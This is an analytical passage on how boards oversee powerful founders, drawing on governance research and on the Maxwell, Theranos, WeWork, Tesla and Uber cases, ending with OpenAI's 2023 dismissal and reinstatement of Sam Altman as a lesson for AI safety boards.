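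Bradley Agle and colleagues (2006) collected charisma ratings for 128 chief executives and found that good results predicted later ratings, but the ratings did not predict later results. People had inferred charisma from success, as critics of Weber's concept suspected. This makes the ratings a weak measure of charisma, but it does little to reduce the risk to an oversight body. Staff who call their founder exceptional because the last model sold well may follow that founder just as loyally.

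### Founders and extreme results

Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, argued for studying how much performance varies rather than its average, because when one person makes the decisions, nobody else moderates that person's good and bad judgements. In large American companies during the 1990s, they found that results varied more where the chief executive had more power, as measured by titles, founder status and being the only insider on the board. These companies were among both the best and the worst performers. Part of the link could run the other way, since volatile businesses may give one person more power in the first place.

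Founders who run their companies often earn good returns for shareholders. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) calculated that investing equally in every large listed American company whose founder was chief executive would have beaten a comparable investment by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002. The advantage was 4.4% a year after he adjusted for differences between the companies. Founders who still run large listed companies have outlasted many who failed, which inflates these figures.

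Adams, Almeida and Ferreira dealt with part of this problem in 2009. They used the number of people who had founded each company, and whether those people had since died, to predict whether a founder was still in charge. Neither fact should depend much on the company's recent performance. They still found an estimated benefit from having a founder as chief executive. A board that defers to a founder may therefore be making a reasonable bet on the shareholders' behalf.

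Founders have also gained power on the boards of young companies. Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked directors joining and leaving companies financed by venture capital. Founders typically control the board at the start. After the second round of funding, control is usually shared, and an independent director has the deciding vote. Investors tended to take control later, but founders of more recent start-ups have kept it for longer. The study does not show what founders do with their votes. Still, a board's habits may form years before the company has a dangerous product or a safety committee.

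### From shareholders' losses to public safety

Investors may tolerate the wider swings in company performance that Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found, since a portfolio of many companies smooths them out. But a safety board cares mostly about the worst outcomes, and even slightly wider swings can make those much more common.

If a hypothetical company's results follow a bell curve, the chance of a disaster, defined here as a result more than three standard deviations below average, is 0.13%. If a second company's results follow a bell curve with the same average but a standard deviation 20% larger, the same disaster is only 2.5 of its own standard deviations below average, and the chance is 0.62%, more than four times as high. The real danger from AI systems could be smaller or larger, because the study measured share prices and profits, and nobody knows whether harm from AI systems would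 follow a bell curve or whether a powerful leader would widen it by as much.

The research on appointments suggests more practical checks. A safety board could ask how many of its members the chief executive did not help choose, which appears to matter more than how many are legally independent. It could ask the same about the managers who write its briefings, since Kim and Lu's results imply that a leader may respond to a stricter board by appointing loyal executives.

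But most of these studies count a board as effective if it limits the chief executive's pay and dismisses a chief executive when the company's shares have done badly. A safety board may have to act when the shares are doing very well, because investors are excited about the release it wants to stop. Directors who are quick to act on poor returns could be especially reluctant to block that release.

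Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A board full of a leader's own appointees shields that leader from pressure, which at most listed companies comes from shareholders who want higher returns. A loyal board could therefore let a cautious founder delay a profitable model for six months of testing, but it would stay just as loyal if the founder stopped being cautious.

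## Founder-led companies whose oversight failed, and one where it worked

Court records and official inspectors' reports show in detail how directors at founder-led companies came to leave a leader alone and, at Uber, how investors forced one out. They can't show how often either happens. Robert Maxwell's companies, Theranos, WeWork and Tesla drew investigators, lawsuits or hostile scrutiny because something seemed to have gone wrong, and nobody compiles a similar record when a board quietly talks a founder out of a mistake. The evidence also varies in strength. A judge made findings about Tesla after a full trial, whereas much of the account of Uber comes from an investor who was suing its founder.

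### Robert Maxwell and the Mirror's cash

In 1984 the British publisher Robert Maxwell bought Mirror Group Newspapers, which owned the *Daily Mirror*, through his private companies. He floated it on the stock market in April 1991 and died at sea that November. His businesses collapsed under their debts, and £450 million had gone missing from their pension funds, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The Maxwell report* (2001), a partisan account.

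Two groups had the formal power to stop Maxwell. Mirror Group's directors could refuse payments to his other companies, and the pension trustees had a duty to keep the fund for its members. But Maxwell chaired both the company and the trustees, and he also headed the firm that managed much of the pension money.

The directors could not see clearly where the cash went. The CFO's *Maxwell report* (2001), which draws on a government inspectors' report, explains that Mirror Group's finance staff collated the daily bank balances, issued small cheques and took the large ones to Maxwell to sign. A central treasury in a different building handled the big transfers to his other companies. According to Accountancy Age, the inspectors also found that Mirror Group's deputy finance director had failed to tell the board about some dealings with Maxwell's private businesses.

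Mirror Group supplied those businesses with £300 million between 1984 and 1990, according to a University of Oxford case study. Maxwell's need for this cash gave the directors very little power over him, although under Emerson's theory it should have given them more. This was because he could take the money through the treasury without asking them, and the executives depended on him for their jobs.

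Maxwell's reputation for making the *Mirror* profitable protected him, as did his habit of suing critics for libel. Government inspectors concluded in 1971 that he couldn't be relied on to run a listed company, yet leading banks lent to him for another twenty years. They accepted shares in his companies as security while he spent £344 million illegally propping up the share price.

Nobody inside the companies stopped Maxwell before he died. According to Hodge (2002), in *Britain*, the inspectors' report took nine years, cost £8.5 million and placed the primary responsibility on him. The inspectors called his son Kevin's conduct during Mirror Group's flotation "inexcusable", but the government decided not to seek any director's disqualification. A jury had acquitted Kevin and his brother Ian of fraud in 1996. The inquiry concentrated on Mirror Group and its flotation, and a minister told Parliament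 that he expected no report on the use of the pension funds (Hansard, 2001). The official account therefore covers the directors in much more detail than the trustees.

### Theranos and its eminent directors

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in California in 2003, promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a retired admiral, Gary Roughead. Fortune (2014) reported that nearly all the outside directors came to the company through Shultz. He had joined the board in 2011 after a ten-minute appointment with Holmes lasted two and a half hours, and he admired her "purity of motivation".

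The board could legally dismiss Holmes. But between 2013 and 2015 she received shares with extra votes that gave her "almost complete voting control", according to a complaint by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2018). A director who tried to dismiss her could expect to lose his seat.

The directors relied on Holmes to tell them whether her own product worked. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board in 2013, testified at her criminal trial that he "had no other source of information on it" (Ordonez, 2021, *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*). The SEC alleged that the company's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu, and that Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. In sworn depositions described by BenefitsPRO (2017), Shultz said he had assumed the technology worked: "I didn't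 probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Roughead said he learned from the press how much the company used other machines, and still didn't ask Holmes about it directly. Theranos replied that the published excerpts gave a misleading picture.

The board had other possible sources of information. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and took his doubts to his grandfather, who believed Holmes. In 2013 Mattis pushed for a side-by-side comparison of the Theranos device with those already on Navy ships. The comparison would have given the directors evidence from outside the company, but it never took place.

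Money seems a weak explanation for the directors' trust. Mattis earned about $150,000 from his board seat and had invested $85,000. Lack of expertise probably mattered more. MedCity News pointed out that the directors weren't equipped to understand the science and the managers didn't try to teach them.

Favourable press coverage made it even harder to doubt Holmes. The SEC alleged that she gave interviews for articles and later used those articles to win over investors. According to the complaint, she also led executives from a pharmacy chain past rows of Theranos's newest analysers in its clinical laboratory, although the company never used those machines to test patients.

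People outside the boardroom stopped Theranos. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker, wrote to federal regulators about inaccurate results, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing its investigation in October 2015. Regulators found multiple failures, and the company closed its laboratories. Holmes gave up her voting control in a 2018 settlement without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025). Faheid (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* that she is due to move in August 2027.

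Of the five cases, Theranos comes closest to a failure of safety oversight. One patient testified that a test had wrongly indicated a miscarriage. The jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients but convicted her of defrauding investors.

### WeWork and the founder's votes

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, disclosed most of its problems in August 2019 in the prospectus for a planned stock market listing. Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, would keep more than half of the votes through supervoting shares with 20 votes each.

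If a founder's shares carry v votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority when his fraction of all the shares is above

**1 ÷ (v + 1)**

If a founder's shares carry 20 votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only 4.8% of the company to hold a majority of the votes. WeWork's board therefore had little formal authority over Neumann that he could capture. Stock exchange rules would also have let WeWork, as a company controlled by one person, operate without independent committees for pay and nominations.

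The information needed to oversee Neumann was also available. *Reading WeWork’s S-1 Is Like Staring Into Adam Neumann’s Soul* (Mashayekhi, 2019) describes what the prospectus disclosed, including leases on buildings that Neumann partly owned and a $500 million credit line. The company had also paid him millions for the right to use the name "We", according to Business Insider. He returned the money after criticism. If he died or became incapacitated, his wife, Rebekah, would help choose the next chief executive. The governance scholar Charles Elson said that someone independent should make that choice, but that it hardly mattered because the family would "remain in control" either way (Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*).

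WeWork was making heavy losses and depended on Neumann to raise money. He had personally won over its largest backer, the Japanese investor SoftBank. The prospectus presented the business as a mission to "elevate the world's consciousness" and tied the founder's votes to charity. The supervoting shares would drop to ten votes each if the Neumanns fell short of their pledge to give $1 billion over ten years, according to Calcalist's *WeWork’s Prospectus*.

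The investors WeWork hoped to attract were unimpressed. In September the company cut the votes to ten per share and barred Neumann's family from the board, as Turner and Tan (2019) reported in *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann*. A founder with ten votes a share still needs only 9.1% of the company for a majority, so the concession was smaller than it sounded. Eleven days later Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes a share, which raised that threshold to 25%. WeWork abandoned the listing, and SoftBank rescued the company and took control.

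Neumann had the votes to refuse, but the company needed cash, and the people who could provide it refused his terms. In this case, the founder kept formal authority while real authority moved elsewhere.

### Tesla and the award nobody negotiated

Tesla's directors had more formal power over their leader, because Elon Musk owned only 21.9% of the shares. In January 2018 they gave him a pay award worth up to $55.8 billion, 250 times the median for comparable companies. A shareholder sued, and after a trial the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick (2024) found in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk had controlled the company for the purposes of this award.

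A four-member board committee was responsible for negotiating with Musk. He gave its chair his proposed terms by phone in April 2017, and Tesla's staff began to model them the next day. When the committee first discussed the award in June, it saw no terms but was told to be ready to approve a plan in July. The company lawyer who ran much of the process reported to Musk and had once been his divorce lawyer. Musk later delayed the work, and changed the timetable or terms just before six of the ten meetings about the award.

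Several directors owed Musk a great deal. Antonio Gracias held interests worth more than $1 billion in Musk's companies, and the two men's families took holidays together. Robyn Denholm, who later chaired the board, made $280 million by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and called the money "life-changing". But every director who took part in the vote supported the award, including Linda Johnson Rice, who had no compromising ties to Musk.

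McCormick explained this partly through Hamdani and Kastiel's idea of the superstar chief executive, whose reputation creates a "distortion field" around the board. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, said of the talks with Musk, "We were not on different sides of things." When Musk lowered his demand, he described it as negotiating against himself.

Tesla's directors worried that Musk would give too much time to his other companies, yet they never asked him to promise Tesla a minimum amount of time. Tesla's general counsel testified that asking "would have been like saying goodbye to Elon". The board deferred to Musk for fear that he would leave, but he hadn't threatened to, and he testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award.

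Outsiders were cautious too. The voting adviser ISS recommended rejecting the award but, according to an internal email, avoided going too deeply into one line of criticism because that would amount to "saying Tesla's board is not strong enough to stand up to Musk".

A second episode is closer to safety oversight. In 2018 Musk settled fraud charges with the SEC over a tweet, and agreed to submit certain public statements to a company lawyer before he made them. A board committee was supposed to oversee this. Musk testified that he himself decided which tweets needed review, waited for as long as he saw fit, and then posted if the lawyer hadn't commented. Denholm knew he did this, and at trial she was unsure whether the committee was meeting all its obligations.

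The directors had a serious defence of the pay award. Musk would receive about 6% more of the company only if its value rose by $600 billion, and it did rise that much. Nearly three quarters of the votes cast by other shareholders had supported the plan. McCormick answered that Musk's 21.9% stake, which would gain about $131 billion from that rise, already gave him a strong incentive, and that the directors never asked whether he needed more. She also found that the company had wrongly told shareholders that key directors were independent.

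McCormick cancelled the award, but Delaware's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. The court held that cancellation was the wrong remedy, in part because it couldn't put everyone back where they had started, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025). The judges chose the "narrower" path and didn't decide whether the award had been fair, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains. They also didn't decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* by Wilson Sonsini, which had advised Tesla's pay committee. McCormick's findings remain the most detailed account of the board's conduct, but no higher court has endorsed her conclusion about control.

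Delaware's legislature had meanwhile made that conclusion hard to reach again. Since March 2025, a shareholder without a majority must generally hold at least a third of the votes to count as controlling a company.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a new award for Musk, worth up to about $1 trillion if the company meets very ambitious targets. By then the threat that Musk might leave was explicit. He had said he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes, and Denholm had warned shareholders that the company might lose him if they voted no.

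### How Uber's investors removed Travis Kalanick

Uber's investors got Travis Kalanick, the ride-hailing company's co-founder and chief executive, to resign on 20 June 2017. The fullest account is the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in a lawsuit against him by Benchmark, the venture capital firm that led the effort. Benchmark swore to the complaint's contents, but no court tested them at trial. Kalanick called the suit a "public and personal attack" without merit, according to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor’s Lawsuit Against Him* (2017).

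Kalanick had about 16% of the votes and Benchmark about 20%, so neither could decide alone. But a year earlier, Benchmark and other shareholders had agreed to expand the board from eight seats to eleven and let Kalanick fill the three new ones. This resembles the bargain in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a successful chief executive gains influence over who will supervise him.

Benchmark alleged that Kalanick obtained those seats by hiding serious problems. He allegedly knew, for example, that the founder of a self-driving start-up Uber was buying had files from a former employer, Google. Benchmark also said that he hadn't disclosed Greyball, a tool that showed officials a fake version of the app so that they couldn't catch drivers in cities that had banned or resisted the service.

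His record gave investors good reason to leave him alone. Fortune (2017) reported that his lawyers pointed out that Benchmark's $12 million stake had grown to more than $7 billion under him. This defence weakened in early 2017, when people he didn't control began to release information. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, Google's self-driving unit sued over the files, and the *New York Times* revealed Greyball. Uber hired an outside law firm, which interviewed more than 200 people. The firm's first recommendation was to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities.

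Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, then persuaded four other major shareholders to support a letter asking Kalanick to resign, according to Fortune (2017). Together they had about 40% of the votes and were prepared to campaign against him publicly. Kalanick signed his resignation that evening.

Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Uber's investors could withstand the consequences of moving against Kalanick, partly because few people seemed ready to leave with him. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but Uber had well over 10,000, and its drivers and passengers had little reason to follow him. The investors' money and reputations also didn't depend on his goodwill.

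Their success was only partial. Two days after resigning, Kalanick appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled, and Benchmark complained that his involvement was driving away candidates to replace him. Uber found a new chief executive in August. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit in January 2018, after SoftBank invested in Uber and the company eliminated its supervoting shares as part of the deal.

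### What the overseers had and lacked

| Company | Timely information | Formal authority | Independence | Ability to survive acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Group | Poor, because a treasury outside the company moved the cash | Strong on paper | Poor, because Maxwell chaired both the company and the trustees | Untested |
| Theranos | Poor, because directors relied on Holmes | Weak once Holmes had the votes | Few financial ties, but great admiration | Untested |
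| WeWork | Good once the prospectus appeared | Weak, because Neumann had most of the votes | Strong among new investors | Strong for new investors, who could refuse to buy |
| Tesla | Mixed, because people who reported to Musk prepared much of it | Strong | Weak among several directors | Directors feared losing Musk |
| Uber | Poor until early 2017, then good | Strong once investors combined their votes | Strong among the main investors | Strong, because few people were likely to follow Kalanick |

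The spread of damaging information distinguishes the success from the failures better than formal authority does. Tesla's directors had ample authority and barely used it, while WeWork's prospective investors had none and still forced Neumann out. At both WeWork and Uber, the founder lost power within months of damaging facts spreading beyond the small circle in which he had kept them.

But the overseers who succeeded were investors protecting their money from a founder who had become costly. Tesla is the better comparison for a safety committee that has to act while the founder is still making everyone richer, because its directors believed the company couldn't do without the leader they were supervising.

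### The case for protecting founders

Investors often know that a founder will be hard to remove and buy the shares anyway. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, explains why this can be sensible. A founder may believe in a plan whose value she can't prove in advance. If investors can dismiss her when the early results disappoint, nobody will find out whether she was right. Control lets her finish the work, and the investors share in any gains. Henry Ford, one of the paper's examples, fell out with early backers who wanted to start selling cars sooner, and later succeeded at a company where he had more control.

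Goshen and Hamdani want courts to leave business strategy to a controlling founder but to examine strictly any deal in which the founder gains at other shareholders' expense. Their approach rules out Maxwell's transfers and would put Neumann's leases and Musk's pay under close scrutiny.

Tesla's business strategy is the best support for the argument. In March 2017, short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had bet against about a fifth of Tesla's shares, and hardly anyone believed the company could mass-produce its new Model 3. Less patient investors might have stopped Musk just before the company's value multiplied. But Musk held only 21.9% of the shares, so the case is clearer evidence for the value of patient shareholders than for that of a founder they can't remove.

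Theranos is a harder case for defenders of founder control. Holmes also had a vision that outsiders couldn't verify, and her voting control protected it from doubters. The defenders' argument depends on investors knowing that they are backing an unproven idea, but Holmes had told hers that the machine already worked. Until someone independently tested that claim, her voting control would have protected an honest visionary and a fraud equally well. Founder control is therefore safer when people who don't answer to the founder can check the product, even if they have no say over strategy.

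Uber's history suggests that founders may also need less protection over time. Investors made large profits by backing Kalanick, then replaced him once the company was large enough to run without him. This fits the statistical evidence that the founder's advantage fades as a company matures. Provisions that end supervoting shares after a fixed number of years are based on the same idea.

These five cases do not show whether control helps a cautious founder delay a profitable but dangerous product, because none of the founders used it that way. Investors' consent is also a weaker argument for founder control where safety is at stake, because people who never invested can be harmed. People who bought shares in WeWork or Tesla could read about the founder's power and decide whether the likely profit was worth the risk, but the patient whom Theranos wrongly led to fear a miscarriage had not agreed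 to any such risk.

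## OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023

Tesla's directors never opposed Elon Musk, so they never learned whether he would have left. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and learned within days how much losing him would harm the company.

Much of the story has since come out under oath. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued Altman and the company in 2024, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in the spring of 2026. But the case was decided on a question of timing, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whose account of the dismissal to believe. The judge in the Tesla case, by contrast, had decided whom to believe about Musk's pay.

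Nearly every witness also had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a competing AI company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, have both founded rivals, and Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were defending their own votes as directors, and Altman was defending his job.

### The 2017 argument over control

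OpenAI's founders argued about one person having too much power long before the board dismissed Altman. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI (2025) told the court that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can reason at least as well as people in every field. Donors gave OpenAI about $133 million between 2016 and 2020, but by 2017 the founders thought they would need billions for computing power.

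The founders spent six weeks that August and September looking for a way to raise the money. Brockman testified that they considered a for-profit subsidiary, a merger with Tesla and a cryptocurrency (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk was willing to create a for-profit company if he controlled it. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* explains that one plan would have given him a majority stake and four of twelve board seats, with one seat for each of the other founders. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company* quotes a message in which he told two of them, "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company."

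The founders still disagree about how long Musk's "initial" control would have lasted. Musk told the jury he expected his majority to shrink quickly as other investors bought in, and four seats out of twelve would not have let him outvote the rest of the board. Altman testified that Musk refused to put any time limit in a contract. He also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

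Sutskever and Brockman rejected the plan in an email on 20 September 2017, telling Musk that it could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). Six years later, Sutskever thought it would be too dangerous to email Altman his concerns about him.

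The other founders' motives were not purely about safety. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* acknowledges that Brockman and Sutskever also preferred a for-profit company. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. He testified that they had argued with Musk over both shares and control, but that control was the issue they could not resolve.

Musk then stopped his regular donations. Brockman saw this as pressure, while Musk testified that he had been losing confidence in his co-founders. Brockman said Musk would resume them only if the others promised to stay for two years, agreed not to recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving, and let him fill two more board seats. They refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

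In Emerson's terms, the founders had depended on one rich donor and ended that dependence by finding another source of money. They created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so OpenAI now depended heavily on Microsoft instead.

### A board that could fire its chief executive

The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the new subsidiary. Investors had no board seats and no vote over who ran the company. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes how OpenAI's charter even allowed them to halt its work on AGI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's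 lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is hardly controversial.

Altman cited the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said that people should not trust any one person with AI, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

Whether the directors could dismiss Altman in practice depended on who was on the board. It had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, including the investor Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive who had worked for Musk and has children with him. That left three employees (Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora). Four votes made a majority, so the independent directors needed only one employee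 to vote with them.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". If he was right, the board had been unable to use its most important power for some time, and became able to only because several people left for unrelated reasons.

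### The case the directors heard

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

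He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who was also a director, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Nothing in the record proves that Altman would have done so. Still, a co-founder with a board seat believed that the directors could consider dismissing the chief executive only if the chief executive did not know.

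The directors had complaints of their own. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that they heard about the launch of ChatGPT through social media. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports instead that she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, the news did not come from Altman. Zilis, then still a director, testified that the whole board had objected.

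Toner also said Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman asked to speak to her about it because he was concerned that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He recalled discussing with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and said he had supported her removal at least at one point, weeks before he voted with her.

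McCauley described three kinds of concern: resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior executives. She said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had joined in 2018 hoping that the nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors, but it could do so only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

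The most specific allegation concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the panel to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and his account differed from Altman's. Toner testified that Altman had also told the board of directors that the model needed no review by the panel.

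If Altman knowingly misreported the legal advice, he weakened a safety check by controlling what other people knew about it. But Murati had first-hand knowledge only of what each man told her. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati called the difference between their accounts a "misalignment", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also testified that she was complaining about "Sam creating chaos", not about safety. She thought he said different things to different people and had trouble making big, controversial decisions.

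Some of the evidence also shows Altman following the rules. The board considered a large contract with Helion, a company trying to produce electricity from nuclear fusion. Zilis found the proposal alarming because Helion's technology was unproven. Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion, but both had disclosed their investments, and neither voted on the deal. Altman's disclosure counts against the idea that he hid everything that might embarrass him.

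### What the directors had not checked

In his deposition, Sutskever said that most or perhaps all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. He had spoken to few of the people he wrote about, and several of his claims were second-hand or even less direct.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | What he had not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported legal advice about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Screenshots from Murati | He had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model |
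| The start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive | He had not asked Lightcap. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has since denied that it fired Altman |
| Altman retaliated against Murati after she criticised him | Murati | He had not asked Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | Whether Altman meant to deceive them or was avoiding a decision |

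Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to these people, because he fully believed Murati. The memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they had. Looking back, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He considered second-hand knowledge useful, but thought it called for further investigation.

He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His vote had made the dismissal possible, so the admission is damaging, but it does not show that his claims were false. Murati later repeated the most serious claim under oath, and Toner and McCauley had their own reasons for distrusting Altman. The directors may have been right about him, but they dismissed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups before checking evidence that came mostly from one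 executive, whose support they would need the next day.

Uber's investors were in a much stronger position when they confronted Travis Kalanick, because an outside law firm had already held an inquiry and much of the damaging information was public. OpenAI's directors could hardly have ordered a similar inquiry without Altman hearing of it. If they shared Sutskever's fear that Altman would then stop their discussions, they had to choose between acting secretly on weak evidence and opening an inquiry they might not be able to finish.

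### The five days

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Brockman chaired the board but was not on the call. The directors also removed him as chair, and he left the company that day. Murati became interim chief executive.

The board publicly gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, and offered no examples. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors had no warning. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, reportedly at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

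McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, as is much of the memo. Whether or not Altman and Brockman said this, the board had told staff little that would counter it.

On Saturday 18 November, executives and directors began to give conflicting explanations for Altman's dismissal. Sutskever had told employees that the board acted to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's safety practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

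Meanwhile, according to Sutskever, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

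Sutskever also testified that, on Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which side had contacted the other first. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday 19 November, negotiations over Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", but did not give the reason. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. Toner testified that the company's offer extended to any other OpenAI employee.

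On Monday 20 November, employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Fried and Reiter give a figure of about 700 out of 770 employees, or 91%. Platformer reported more than 95% by mid-afternoon, which is at least 732 people. Platformer's figure is the better guide to the final count because people kept signing as the letter went round. Sutskever also signed, and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

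Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events.

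### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and replace him. They appointed two new chief executives in three days, and neither Microsoft nor the other investors could legally stop them.

The independent directors were also fairly independent of Altman. McCauley had joined the board before he became chief executive in 2019. Toner joined in 2021, so she was a co-opted director by the measure that Coles and colleagues use, but she voted against him. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer raised a different doubt about her independence, which was her past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. The link is remote, but it would have looked worse to OpenAI's staff if they had known about the merger talks.

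The board was much weaker at getting and checking information. For years it learned of important events late, and when warnings finally came, it did not verify them. But its greatest weakness was that it could not survive the consequences of acting.

Two conditions make a walkout likely in the exit-threat game, and both were present at OpenAI. Microsoft had offered jobs to all the employees, and the share sale was in doubt without Altman. The letter then showed each employee what nearly all the others expected to do. Since the game's threshold is 40%, the directors could have held firm only if they believed more than half of the signatories were bluffing.

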